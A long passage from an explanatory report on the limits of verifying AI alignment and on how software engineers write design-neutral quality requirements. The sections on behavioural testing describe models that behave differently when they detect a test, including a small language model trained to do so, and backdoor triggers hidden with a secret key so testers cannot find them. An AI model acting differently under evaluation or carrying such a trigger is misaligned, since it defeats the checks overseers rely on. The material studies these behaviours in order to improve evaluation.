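Melo and colleagues also argue for architecture, but they start from their behavioural definition. Suppose a verifier could read any model's code and always report correctly whether the model is aligned. A programmer could then write a model that runs the verifier on its own code, gives an unacceptable output if the report is "aligned", and gives only acceptable outputs if the report is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

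This is an instance of Rice's theorem. For any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. An inspector can likewise count a network's layers. Rules about architecture have this advantage, but the number of layers doesn't guarantee the safe behaviour people want.

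Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should guarantee alignment through the architecture rather than try to impose it on an arbitrary model afterwards. They propose starting from a finite set of components proven to be aligned and combining them only through operations that preserve alignment.

Rice's theorem gives this conclusion limited support, because the theorem concerns a single method that must give the right answer for every possible program. A developer needs a proof about one program, and an inspector may reject any program that nobody has proved safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) cites the eBPF verifier as a working example. The verifier admits an extension to an operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe, so it rejects some safe extensions.

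The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that the behaviour of a program with a limited number of states that must finish within a fixed number of steps can be decided by checking every case. Melo and colleagues make the same point about neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, as does a recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps. If its input is $L$ bits long, a checker can run all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge to each output.

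Few real systems are small enough for this. Melo and colleagues give $2^{80}$ as an example of a tractable number of steps, and ten characters of plain text at eight bits each already allow $2^{80}$ inputs. Running a program for $T$ steps shows whether it does something forbidden within those steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take roughly that long on some programs, because a program can again consult the checker and do the opposite of its answer.

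Such programs seem to be rare among programs not designed to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. The programs had at most 24 instructions, so the figures are weak evidence about how long a trained model might behave well before doing harm.

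### What kind of architecture the argument supports

Melo and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less work than checking every input. The system runs the judge on each output and, if the output fails, returns a harmless default instead. This guarantees alignment, as they define it, for any model that always finishes running. The guarantee comes from the system architecture, so the network inside could have any layout or training.

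Developers often run a language model in a loop until it signals that it has finished, so the agent might never stop. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop after a set number of steps, which again works with any network. Guaranteed stopping makes alignment decidable in principle, though they acknowledge that it doesn't make the agent aligned. A judge that approves each step separately could still miss harm that comes from the whole sequence, so the judge must also evaluate complete runs.

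Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check on one finite system doesn't cover what the system becomes after modifying itself. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950), no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no procedure can certify safety across all the finite forms a system might take. This is a serious problem for a certificate meant to last through unlimited self-modification. A regulator could instead require a new check after every change. Each check would then cover only one finite system, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such a check is decidable, though it might take far too long.

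### What finite testing leaves open

In practice, most evaluators send a model inputs and grade its outputs. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what this can establish about behaviour outside the tests. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all possible histories of interaction with the model, and $\mathcal{H}_E$ the finite set that can occur in an evaluation $E$. A hypothesis $\theta$ describes how the model would act in every history. It assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$ to each action $a$, given the history $h$ and any clue $z$ about whether the interaction is a test. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

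1. The evaluator sees behaviour only in $\mathcal{H}_E$.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which the model's behaviour depends on $z$.
3. Two hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, give the same action probabilities throughout $\mathcal{H}_E$ but different ones elsewhere.

Then both hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible set of test results $D$:

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D).$$

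The proof multiplies the probabilities of the actions along each history. Every factor is the same under both hypotheses, so the products are equal too, and no analysis of the results can distinguish the two hypotheses.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption, since tests can't separate two hypotheses that agree on all of them. The theorem shows that an evaluator who draws conclusions about untested behaviour needs a reason beyond the tests to rule out $\theta'$. That reason might come from how the developer trained the model, how the system is built, or what an inspector finds inside it.

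Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that must cross a grid without falling into lava. Guardrails are always present in the tests, but only half the time in use. One version of the agent always steers away from the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to respond differently depending on whether its instructions signalled a test, which confirms that real networks can behave this way.

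A model can only react to a difference that it can observe. Let $R$ be the setting, test or use, with each equally likely, and let $Z$ be everything the model observes. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$, in natural-logarithm units, measures how much $Z$ reveals about $R$. Let $V$ be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Santos-Grueiro shows that

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

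If the observations reveal nothing about the setting, the model's actions have the same probabilities in both settings. If $I(Z;R)$ is 0.02, the probabilities can differ by at most 20 percentage points, so even a small clue allows a large difference. Evaluators can weaken the clue by making tests resemble real use, which doesn't require knowing the architecture.

### How many tests it takes

Testing can also fail simply because the dangerous condition is rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers tested it on few snowy roads and whose buyer lives where it often snows. Call the condition that brings out the bad behaviour a trigger. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a random test input contains it, and $m$ the number of independent tests. The probability that every test misses it is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.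 If the trigger occurs once in 100,000 inputs, then 10,000 tests all miss it with probability

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905,$$

or about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of meeting it at least once takes about 300,000 tests.

Srivastava turns this into a bound on how well a tester can estimate the average harm in use, $R_{\text{dep}}$. Let $\delta$, which is larger than $\varepsilon$, be the minimum probability of the trigger in use. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and $L$ is the difference between its average with the trigger and its average without. The tester is passive, which means drawing inputs at random from the test distribution, and sees only outputs. The tester has no inputs from real use. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one, assuming that their outputs are indistinguishable without the trigger and completely different with it. For any estimate $\hat{R}$,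 the expected error for at least one of the two models is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{R} - R_{\text{dep}}| \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If no test contains the trigger, the results fit both models equally well. The two models' average harm in use differs by at least $\delta L$, so no single estimate can be close to both values. If there are 10,000 tests, the trigger appears in one test input per 100,000 but in half of real inputs, and $L = 1$, then the expected error is at least 0.11.

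An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon),$$

which in the same example is only about 0.000002. The proof scatters the triggers at random among all possible inputs, so that no way of choosing inputs beats chance. That makes triggers about as rare in use as in testing, and leaves very little harm to misjudge. The bound therefore doesn't show that adaptive testers would miss a common danger. A tester who suspects that snow matters can test the car in snow.

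Srivastava adds a cryptographic assumption to hide a common danger from an adaptive tester. The trigger is a mathematical relation that someone with a secret key can easily produce in an input but a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding. The trigger could then be present in every real input and still escape testing. The result concerns deliberate sabotage by someone who also controls the inputs.

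### Looking inside

Srivastava's alternative is a *probe*, a program that reads a model's internals and reports whether the trigger is active. Let $\alpha_0$ be the probability that the probe is right when the trigger is absent, and $\alpha_1$ the probability that it is right when the trigger is present. Its quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. To estimate $R_{\text{dep}}$ within a tolerance $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of failure of at most $\eta$, Srivastava states that it is enough to have

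$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from testing and the same number from real use. The formula assumes that the trigger is simply on or off, that the probe is better than guessing, and that the inputs are independent samples. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, it gives about 62,000 of each.

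The rarity of the trigger in testing doesn't appear in this formula, but looking inside may not be what removes the difficulty, because the white-box tester also has inputs from real use, which the black-box tester lacks. With such inputs, a black-box tester could run the model on them, score the outputs and average the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 740 inputs would be enough for the same tolerance. The probe saves the work of scoring outputs from real use.

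The proof also has gaps. In correcting for the probe's mistakes, Srivastava simplifies an expression to the average harm when the trigger is present, but the expression equals that harm multiplied by the trigger's frequency in use. The proof also treats every test input as evidence about harm when the trigger is present. If the trigger occurs once in 100,000 test inputs, a sample of 62,000 will probably not contain it. The formula therefore doesn't establish how many inputs a white-box tester needs.

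Even a corrected bound would depend on the architecture. It would apply only if the network represents the trigger in a form that a probe can read, and measuring $\alpha_1$ would require known examples of the trigger. A probe built for one network's layers can't simply be attached to a different network. If a model writes out its reasoning, an overseer can get a partial view of its internals without a probe, but that also depends on the model's design.

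### Requirements that nobody can fully check

These results limit what people can check, but people can still state the requirement. Srivastava's bounds depend on an exact statement of it, since they measure how far an estimate is from the true value of $R_{\text{dep}}$. Pérez-Acle notes that "never perform the forbidden action" has a short, exact definition in ordinary arithmetic. However, no procedure can eventually confirm every program that complies with it.

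Someone drafting a standard can weaken the requirement to one that tests can support. For example, about three million independent tests without a leak would give 95% confidence that an assistant leaks less than once in a million messages. This approach works for any architecture, but the result applies only to messages like those in the tests.

Pérez-Acle recommends wording requirements so that a visible action proves compliance, such as "publishes a signed attestation before acting". A finite record can show whether a system has done this, and nothing the system does later can undo the proof. Like a ban on harmful actions, this wording doesn't depend on the system's design. But compliance guarantees only that the system published the attestation. Whether the action that followed was safe depends on what the attestation certifies and how its signer determined that.

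## How software engineers write quality requirements: studies of documents and practice

Documents from commercial software projects give some idea of how often engineers write requirements without naming a design. The difficult cases are *quality attributes*, such as security, reliability and speed, which are properties of a whole system rather than of a single function. Engineers traditionally call requirements for these attributes "non-functional", and usually explain that a functional requirement describes what a system does, while a non-functional one describes how it does it. If that were right, most requirements for security and reliability would depend on the design.

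### What 530 requirements describe

Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, checked this against 11 requirements documents from five companies. Some of the documents were for business software, in fields such as finance, and others were for embedded systems such as railway equipment. They contained 1,841 requirements, and the companies had labelled 346 of these as non-functional or as belonging to some quality attribute. The researchers dropped 56 that were too vague to understand or that concerned the development process. They split others that made several demands at once, which left them with 530 single requirements. They then sorted these by what each one describes:

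| What the requirement describes | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour visible from outside (black-box) | 273 | 51.5% | The system handles up to a stated number of trains per line |
| Internal behaviour (glass-box) | 123 | 23.2% | Critical software components restart after a failure |
| Representation | 134 | 25.3% | The system runs on the operating system OS/2 |

"Representation" covers technical form, such as the programming language, the platform or the look of the screens.

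Three quarters of the requirements therefore describe behaviour, and Eckhardt and colleagues conclude that most requirements called "non-functional" are misnamed. The 51.5% in the first row is the more relevant figure for design-neutral wording, because a requirement about internal behaviour usually assumes that some internal part exists. Engineers could have written tests of the whole system for this half without knowing its design. Only 85 of the 530 requirements, or 16%, explicitly concern the system's architecture, although researchers often stress the link between architecture and quality.

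About a fifth of the 530 requirements ask for ordinary functions and arguably should never have been labelled quality requirements. They don't explain the result, because the group that contains them was about as likely as the rest to describe the system's external behaviour.

More than half of the 86 reliability requirements describe external behaviour, for example by setting a minimum average time between failures. Most efficiency requirements also describe external behaviour, by limiting the time between two events that a user could observe. Maintainability is the only attribute for which internal behaviour is the largest category, which makes sense because it concerns the people who work on the inside of the system.

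The 104 security requirements are more mixed, and many only cite a standard or a security class. Among the rest, 54% describe behaviour visible from outside the system, such as asking for a password. Another 39% describe internal behaviour, such as encrypting messages between two subsystems, and 7% describe representation.

Only 18 of the 396 behavioural requirements use probabilities, and most of the others state a plain rule about what should happen. A limit such as one leak per million messages would have been unusual in these documents.

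### What the counts cannot show

The wording of a requirement can decide its category. Eckhardt and colleagues classified "The system shall authenticate the user" as outside behaviour, but "The system shall contain an authentication component" as internal. An engineer could have written either sentence for the same purpose. So the counts show that engineers often write neutral requirements, but not how many of the others *had* to mention a part of the system.

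The categories are also only a rough guide to neutrality. The researchers classed a rule that nobody may modify or delete a submitted offer as internal because it concerns the system's stored state, but the rule would make just as much sense in an office with paper files. They classed "There has to be an authentication mechanism" as outside behaviour, although it asks for a mechanism.

Even the researchers found the requirements difficult to classify. In *How to specify Non-functional Requirements to support seamless modeling?*, Eckhardt, Méndez Fernández and Vogelsang (2015) had two people independently classify a small sample. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for the distinction between outside behaviour, internal behaviour and representation was −0.03 in the first round and 0.34 in the second.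 The team then refined its rules and classified the full set as a pair, discussing each requirement, so the final percentages have no independent check.

A requirement that mentions no design can still depend on a particular system. One finance document sets a minimum for availability, the share of time that a system is working, followed by the sentence "That is the current value." The author took the number from an existing system. A requirement can also largely determine the architecture without mentioning it. Availability of 99.999% allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so the developer usually needs spare machines ready to take over.

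Eckhardt and colleagues chose requirements by their labels, using documents from companies willing to share confidential material. They present the results as a first attempt, and they did not examine whether the finished systems met the requirements.

### Requirements that appear after a design choice

A finished document doesn't show the order in which people worked out its contents. Nuseibeh (2001), in *Weaving together requirements and architecture*, extends Swartout and Balzer's argument about specification and implementation to the early stages of large projects. In his "Twin Peaks" model, developers go back and forth between requirements and architecture, adding detail to both as they go.

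Nuseibeh gives practical reasons for working this way. Users often recognise what they want only when they see a prototype. A team that buys ready-made software has to compare its requirements with what the available packages can do. Requirements also change during a project, so waiting for a final list can take too long. In a longer version, *Weaving the Software Development Process Between Requirements and Architectures*, he adds that people often supply candidate architectures as part of the requirements. He bases these claims on experience that he and his colleagues had with industrial projects. He makes an exception for well-understood problems and strict contracts.

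The model still separates descriptions of the problem from descriptions of the solution. Nuseibeh objects only to finishing the requirements before considering a design.

Heyman, Yskout and colleagues, in *The Security Twin Peaks*, show in more detail how a design choice leads to new requirements. They use security patterns, which are standard solutions to common security problems, and work through an online shop:

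1. The shop's goal is to trace every purchase securely to a customer, so that it bills the right person.
2. The architect chooses a general strategy, which is to make customers prove who they are before they buy.
3. The strategy divides the goal into three. The shop must identify users, authenticate them (check that they are who they say they are), and sell only to authenticated users.
4. The team looks for conflicts. Identifying users might break a promise of anonymity, so the team limits that promise to people who are only browsing.
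5. For authentication, the architect picks a pattern called the Authentication Enforcer. A new component intercepts each request for access and has a separate provider check the customer's credentials, such as a password.
6. The pattern brings requirements of its own. The new component must intercept the requests, the provider must return its answer in an agreed form, and credentials must not travel as readable text. Attackers must not be able to steal or forge credentials, and no other part of the shop may do its own authentication.
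7. The team looks for conflicts again. If an existing component needed readable connections so that auditors could inspect them, for instance, the architect might have to choose another pattern.

Heyman and colleagues mention another strategy for step 2, in which the shop accepts orders without authentication, sends an invoice to the address the buyer typed in, and ships the goods only after payment. This shop has the same step 1 goal as the first, but it has no customer passwords, so it doesn't need a requirement to protect them.

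In Jackson and Zave's terms, the password design relies on an extra assertion about the environment, that only the customer knows the password. If a thief learns it, the shop will bill the wrong person even if the new component works exactly as specified. The requirement to protect passwords keeps that assertion true. Someone writing a standard for online shops before seeing any designs could include the original goal, but would have to guess at requirements like this one.

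The same thing happens if a developer uses a program to restrict an email assistant's outgoing mail to approved addresses. The developer then needs a new requirement that the assistant can't edit the list of those addresses.

The online shop is an invented example, and Heyman and colleagues had not yet tried their method on industrial projects. The example shows how a design choice can create security requirements, but not how often this happens or whether the method finds requirements that other teams would miss.

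### Making "reliable" testable

"The system shall be reliable" is neutral about design, but nobody could test it. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for turning such statements into *quality attribute scenarios*. Barbacci, Ellison and colleagues (2003), in *Quality Attribute Workshops (QAWs), Third Edition*, describe a one-day workshop in which 5 to 30 people with a stake in a system propose scenarios, vote on them and refine the most popular. A refined scenario has six parts:

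- the *stimulus*, a condition that affects the system;
- the *source* of the stimulus;
- the *environment*, meaning the conditions at the time, such as normal or peak load;
- the *artifact*, the thing that the stimulus affects;
- the *response*, what should happen as a result;
- the *response measure*, which says how to judge the response.

For the online shop, "reliable" could become either of these two scenarios, with invented figures:

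| Part | An order from a customer | A fault inside the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A customer | Faulty hardware |
| Stimulus | Places an order | A database server stops working |
| Environment | The busiest hour of the day | The busiest hour of the day |
| Artifact | The shop as a whole | The database server |
| Response | The shop records the order once and confirms it | The shop keeps taking orders and loses none that it has confirmed |
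| Measure | Within 5 seconds for 99.9% of orders | Back to normal speed within 30 seconds |

The first scenario would apply to a shop of any design, and a tester could check it by placing orders and timing the replies. But the shop might pass this test every day for a year only because no server failed in that time. The second scenario covers that rare failure directly, so a tester has to know that the shop has a database server and be able to switch it off, although customers could still observe the response from outside.

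Whether a scenario must name a part of the system depends on the attribute. In *Quality Attribute Scenarios in Practice*, a section of a software architecture textbook, the artifact in a performance scenario is always the system's services. In an availability scenario, it is the resource that must stay available, such as a processor, a communication channel or storage. Barbacci and colleagues label this field "Artifact (If Known)" in their template, which allows for cases where the writer doesn't know the artifact.

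A requirement for modifiability, meaning how easily people can change a system, can depend on the system's design through the measure it uses. The textbook's preferred measure is the time and money that a change takes. When these are hard to predict, engineers often count the modules that the change affects instead. That count is hard to compare across designs, because a program written as a single module always gets the best possible score of one.

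Engineers can sometimes write a requirement without naming a specific component. For example, "If any single machine fails, the shop loses no confirmed orders" applies to any arrangement of machines, though the tester must find out what the machines are. Similar wording would be harder to apply inside a neural network, where it is unclear what counts as a single component.

Naming a part can also weaken a requirement. In one of Barbacci and colleagues' examples, a garage door opener that senses an object in the door's path must stop the door in less than one millisecond. The refined version names the motion sensor and the motion-control software as the artifact. An opener with a broken sensor would never sense the object, so it would satisfy the requirement even while closing the door on a bicycle. The template does raise the question of how large an object must be for the sensor to detect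 it. Measuring the time from when the object enters the door's path would make the requirement cover a broken sensor, and it would no longer need to mention sensing.

The institute intends these workshops to take place before the software architecture exists. *Quality Attribute Workshop Participants Handbook* (Barbacci, Ellison and colleagues, 2000) describes an earlier method, in which participants also applied the scenarios to pieces of a proposed architecture. In one of its security scenarios, an attacker gets past the firewall. Even in the 2003 version, participants hear a presentation of the current architectural plans before they suggest scenarios, which is close to what Nuseibeh recommends.

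### Who writes the requirements, and when

In many projects, the architect decides the quality requirements without a workshop. Ameller, Ayala and colleagues interviewed 13 software architects from 12 organisations in Spain, about one project each, for *Non-functional Requirements in Software Architecture Practice* (2012). Jordi Cabot, one of the researchers, writes in a summary on the blog Modeling Languages that the architect, not the client, usually defined these requirements. In *Non-functional requirements in architectural decision-making*, Ameller, Ayala Martínez and colleagues write that architects often start from incomplete requirements, which they change and add to as they make design decisions.

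This fits the Twin Peaks account, but it is a problem if requirements are meant to constrain the design. An architect who writes both the requirements and the design can choose requirements that the preferred design already meets. Written records might let someone else notice, but projects seldom documented these requirements, and the documents usually fell out of date, according to Eckhardt and colleagues' summary of the Spanish interviews. The architects mostly claimed that the finished systems met the requirements, although the projects had validated only a few types of requirement.

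The researchers found the Spanish organisations through their own contacts. Most were small or medium-sized, and only two projects were in critical fields, one in aerospace and one in banking. Practice may well be stricter on projects where failures can kill people.

*How Do Software Architects Specify and Validate Quality Requirements?*, which also combines interviews with a survey of professionals, reports that people commonly specify quality requirements. It finds that they rarely use automated techniques to validate them, partly because the available tools are inadequate. The two studies agree that checking is weak but differ on how often anyone writes the requirements down.

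### Requirements for systems that learn

With machine learning, engineers must also decide what a requirement should apply to. Habibullah and Horkoff (2021), in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, interviewed ten practitioners and found that a quality requirement could concern the trained model, the data or the whole system. A requirement for accurate labels in the training data, for example, applies to a model with any network architecture. It is still architecture-relative, because a hand-written program has no training data. So is "retrainability", which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) includes among the qualities that still lack agreed definitions and scales of measurement.

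*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) reports a survey in which about 70% of practitioners named data quality as a requirement that plays a major role in their projects. About 43% named the model's reliability and 38% its explainability, while 11% said their projects didn't consider quality requirements. Aligning requirements with data was among the most difficult parts of the work for 57%. These answers describe what practitioners think matters, and those who worry about data quality may still have no written requirement for it.

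For systems built on large language models, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* describes a growing practice of writing requirements directly as tests. A team assembles example inputs with reference answers, rules for scoring the outputs, and a passing threshold. It keeps the tests under version control and runs them throughout the system's life. Requirements written this way don't depend on the system's architecture, because any model that accepts the inputs can be tested this way, and they are exact enough to bind a developer.

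Defining a requirement by its test also removes the distinction between meeting the requirement and passing the test. Suppose a team defines "never leaks a private file" as no leaks in response to a set of 1,000 hostile emails. An assistant that passes has met the requirement by definition, even if it would leak the file in response to the next email. Engineers who discovered that leak would presumably add the email to the set, but their reason would be the original sentence about private files, which the test set was supposed to replace.

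## What structure does to security and reliability in deployed software

Software architects often say that security and reliability emerge from a system's structure rather than from any single piece of code. If so, changing the structure should affect how well a system meets the same requirement. Records of real software give some evidence on this, if "structure" is taken broadly to include the programming language, dependencies between files, duplicate components, and the connections between parts.

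### Memory safety in Android

A running program keeps its data in numbered memory cells. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems, a program can read or write a cell without checking what the cell is for. Suppose a program sets aside 16 cells for a name and then copies in a name of 20 characters. The last four characters overwrite whatever is stored next. By choosing those characters carefully, an attacker may be able to run their own code on the device. This bug is called a buffer overflow. In a related bug, "use after free", a program gives back a block of memory but later uses its old address, when the block may hold something else. Memory-safety bugs like these have been the main source of Android's security vulnerabilities since its first release, according to the Android Open Source Project.

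A *memory-safe* language prevents these bugs by construction, so programmers don't have to remember the checks. When a Rust program looks up an item in a list, it checks that the position exists and stops if it doesn't. Rust's compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine code, tracks which part of the program owns each block of memory and rejects any program that might use a block after its owner has released it. Java and Kotlin, the other memory-safe languages in Android, release a block only when nothing in the program can reach it.

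Phone owners have always wanted the same thing, which is that a stranger can't take over a phone by sending it a picture. What changed was how Google built the software. Around 2019 it began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. The results come from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*:

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
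|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Below 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% |

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell by 62% from 2019 to 2022. Their share of all vulnerabilities fell partly because other kinds became more common. The figures imply about 70 of these in 2019 and about 150 in 2022. Memory-safety bugs made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2022 but 86% of the critical ones.

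Vander Stoep estimates the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities at 0.2 per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on one bug in about five million lines, and Google caught that bug before release. If such bugs occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true Rust rate extends to about 1.1 per million lines, still some 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The comparison favours Rust in one respect, because people have had much longer to find bugs in the older C and C++ code.

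Age also complicates the yearly figures. Vulnerabilities become rarer as code gets older, because people find and fix them. If they last $\lambda$ years on average, then code that is $t$ years old has

$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

times the density of new code. Google uses an average of 2.5 years in its simulation of a project like Android, which makes five-year-old code about 7.4 times safer than new code. A project that simply stopped adding code would therefore see its numbers fall too. Android kept growing, and most of its code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. So ageing accounts for much of the improvement in the old code, and the choice of language explains why the new code didn't bring a fresh supply of bugs.

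Google also made other improvements to Android's security during these years, including better bug-detection tools and more testing on random inputs. It acknowledges that the link with language is a correlation, but points out that other projects adopted the same tools without a comparable shift. No version of Android stayed with C++ for comparison. Still, the explanation is unusually well supported for a correlation, because anyone can check that the compiler rejects the faulty programs.

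Counts for 2026 will be harder to interpret. Arghire (2026) reports in *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Android's monthly updates fixed 25 vulnerabilities in October and more than 200 in November. A jump like that reflects how many bugs people found and fixed more than how many the code contained. AI is also changing which bugs people find. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports Google's finding that the vulnerabilities AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

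Guarantees "by construction" also have limits. An operating system has to do some things that a compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware, so Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe". The compiler's guarantee holds only if the code in those blocks is correct. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and the near-miss was a buffer overflow in one of them. The bug was impossible to exploit because Android's memory allocator, the component that hands out memory, had put guard areas around the data. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, describes memory-safety bugs in Rust's own standard libraries, some of which ordinary safe code can trigger.

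Changing the language also doesn't have to affect the system architecture. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google replaced old C code in giflib, an image-processing library, with compatible Rust code that runs about as fast. The library can fill the same role in the system, but its Rust code rules out most memory-safety bugs.

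### Design flaws and security bugs

Evidence about the arrangement of a program's files is weaker. Feng, Kazman and colleagues (2016), in *Towards an Architecture-centric Approach to Security Analysis*, looked for four design flaws in ten open-source projects, including the Chromium browser and the Tomcat web server:

- an *unstable interface*, a file that many others depend on and that keeps changing along with them;
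- a *modularity violation*, in which developers keep changing two files together although neither refers to the other;
- *improper inheritance*, for example when a general component depends on a specialised version of itself;
- a *cross-module cycle*, in which groups of files that should be independent depend on each other.

For each file, the researchers counted the flaws it was involved in and the security bugs developers had fixed in it. They then grouped files by number of flaws and measured the correlation between that number and the average number of security bugs in each group. The correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the projects and averaged 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship. Files involved in an unstable interface had on average almost five times as many security bugs as the average file.

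In Tomcat, for example, two configuration files had the same memory leak, and neither referred to the other. Developers changed them together 31 times, and anyone who didn't know about the connection could easily have fixed one and missed the other.

The correlations probably overstate the link between flaws and security bugs, because averaging hides the variation among files with the same number of flaws. Suppose files with no flaws have no security bugs, files with one flaw have either 0 or 10, and files with two have either 0 or 20, with each outcome equally common. The averages of 0, 5 and 10 correlate perfectly with the number of flaws, even though that number is a poor guide to how many bugs any particular file has.

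The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the researchers' tool detects unstable interfaces and modularity violations partly from which files developers changed together, including in security fixes. A fix that touches a dozen files adds to those files' security-bug counts and also makes the tool more likely to flag them.

Few of the projects labelled their security bugs, so Feng and colleagues used a text classifier to identify them. In tests, about 7 to 9% of the reports it marked as security bugs were something else. They repeated the analysis with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities for three projects. The correlation was 0.99 for PHP, but 0.78 for Tomcat and 0.69 for the Apache HTTP Server. They acknowledge that correlation doesn't prove causation, and that poor communication or rapidly changing requirements might cause both the flaws and the bugs.

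*Understanding Software Vulnerabilities Related to Architectural Security Tactics* (Santos, Peruma and colleagues, 2017) uses "architecture" in a different sense. A security tactic is a standard design solution, such as authenticating users or validating inputs. Experts read vulnerability reports and fixes for three large projects and decided whether each vulnerability involved a tactic. The researchers combined these results with a separate classification based on a public catalogue of weaknesses, and the two methods agreed on 88 to 93% of cases.

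| Project | Vulnerabilities analysed | Tied to a security tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 949 | 403 (42.5%) |
| PHP | 163 | 63 (38.7%) |
| Thunderbird (an email program) | 668 | 255 (38.2%) |

*An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities* (Santos, Tarrit and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, describes three ways such weaknesses arise. An architect may leave out a necessary tactic, for instance by letting two computers exchange encryption keys without checking each other's identity. Or the architect may choose an unsuitable tactic, such as trusting messages because of the internet address they seem to come from. Finally, programmers may implement a sound design incorrectly. In one example, a website records a successful login by storing the value "1" in the visitor's browser, where an attacker can type it in without logging in.

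The 2017 study attributes many of the vulnerabilities to faulty implementation of tactics that the projects had already adopted. Chromium used the most tactics and also had the highest share of vulnerabilities tied to them. A list of a product's security mechanisms is therefore poor evidence that the product is secure. The Chromium result doesn't mean that tactics make software less secure, though, since a project with more defences has more places where a defence can fail.

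The size of the category depends on how the researchers defined it. The largest group, 303 vulnerabilities, concerned input validation, and a programmer might regard a missing input check as an ordinary coding mistake. The vulnerabilities in the category also weren't consistently harder to repair. Fixing them didn't involve significantly more or fewer files than fixing the others, which is surprising if they reflect problems deep in the design.

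### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers often protect hardware by installing three copies of a part and following the majority. This works well against wear because the copies tend to wear out at different times. Three copies of the same program would all contain the same mistakes, so in *N-version programming* separate people write each version from one specification. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

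Engineers had already used the idea when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

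Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. To find how often failures should coincide, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of version $i$. If the versions fail independently, the probabilities that none of them fails on a given test, and that exactly one does, are

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i \frac{P_0\,p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The probability that more than one version fails on a test is $1 - P_0 - P_1$, where $P_0$ is the probability that none fail and $P_1$ the probability that exactly one does. If the versions failed independently, their observed failure rates would give about 130 tests in a million on which more than one failed. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, and on two of these, eight versions failed at once.

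Some pairs were much worse than this average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests. Version 20, from California, failed 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed. Independence would predict about 0.3 shared failures. Version 20 also shared 325 failures with version 3, so a system that combined versions 3, 8 and 20 would have lacked a correct majority on at least 325 tests, making it slightly worse than version 8 alone.

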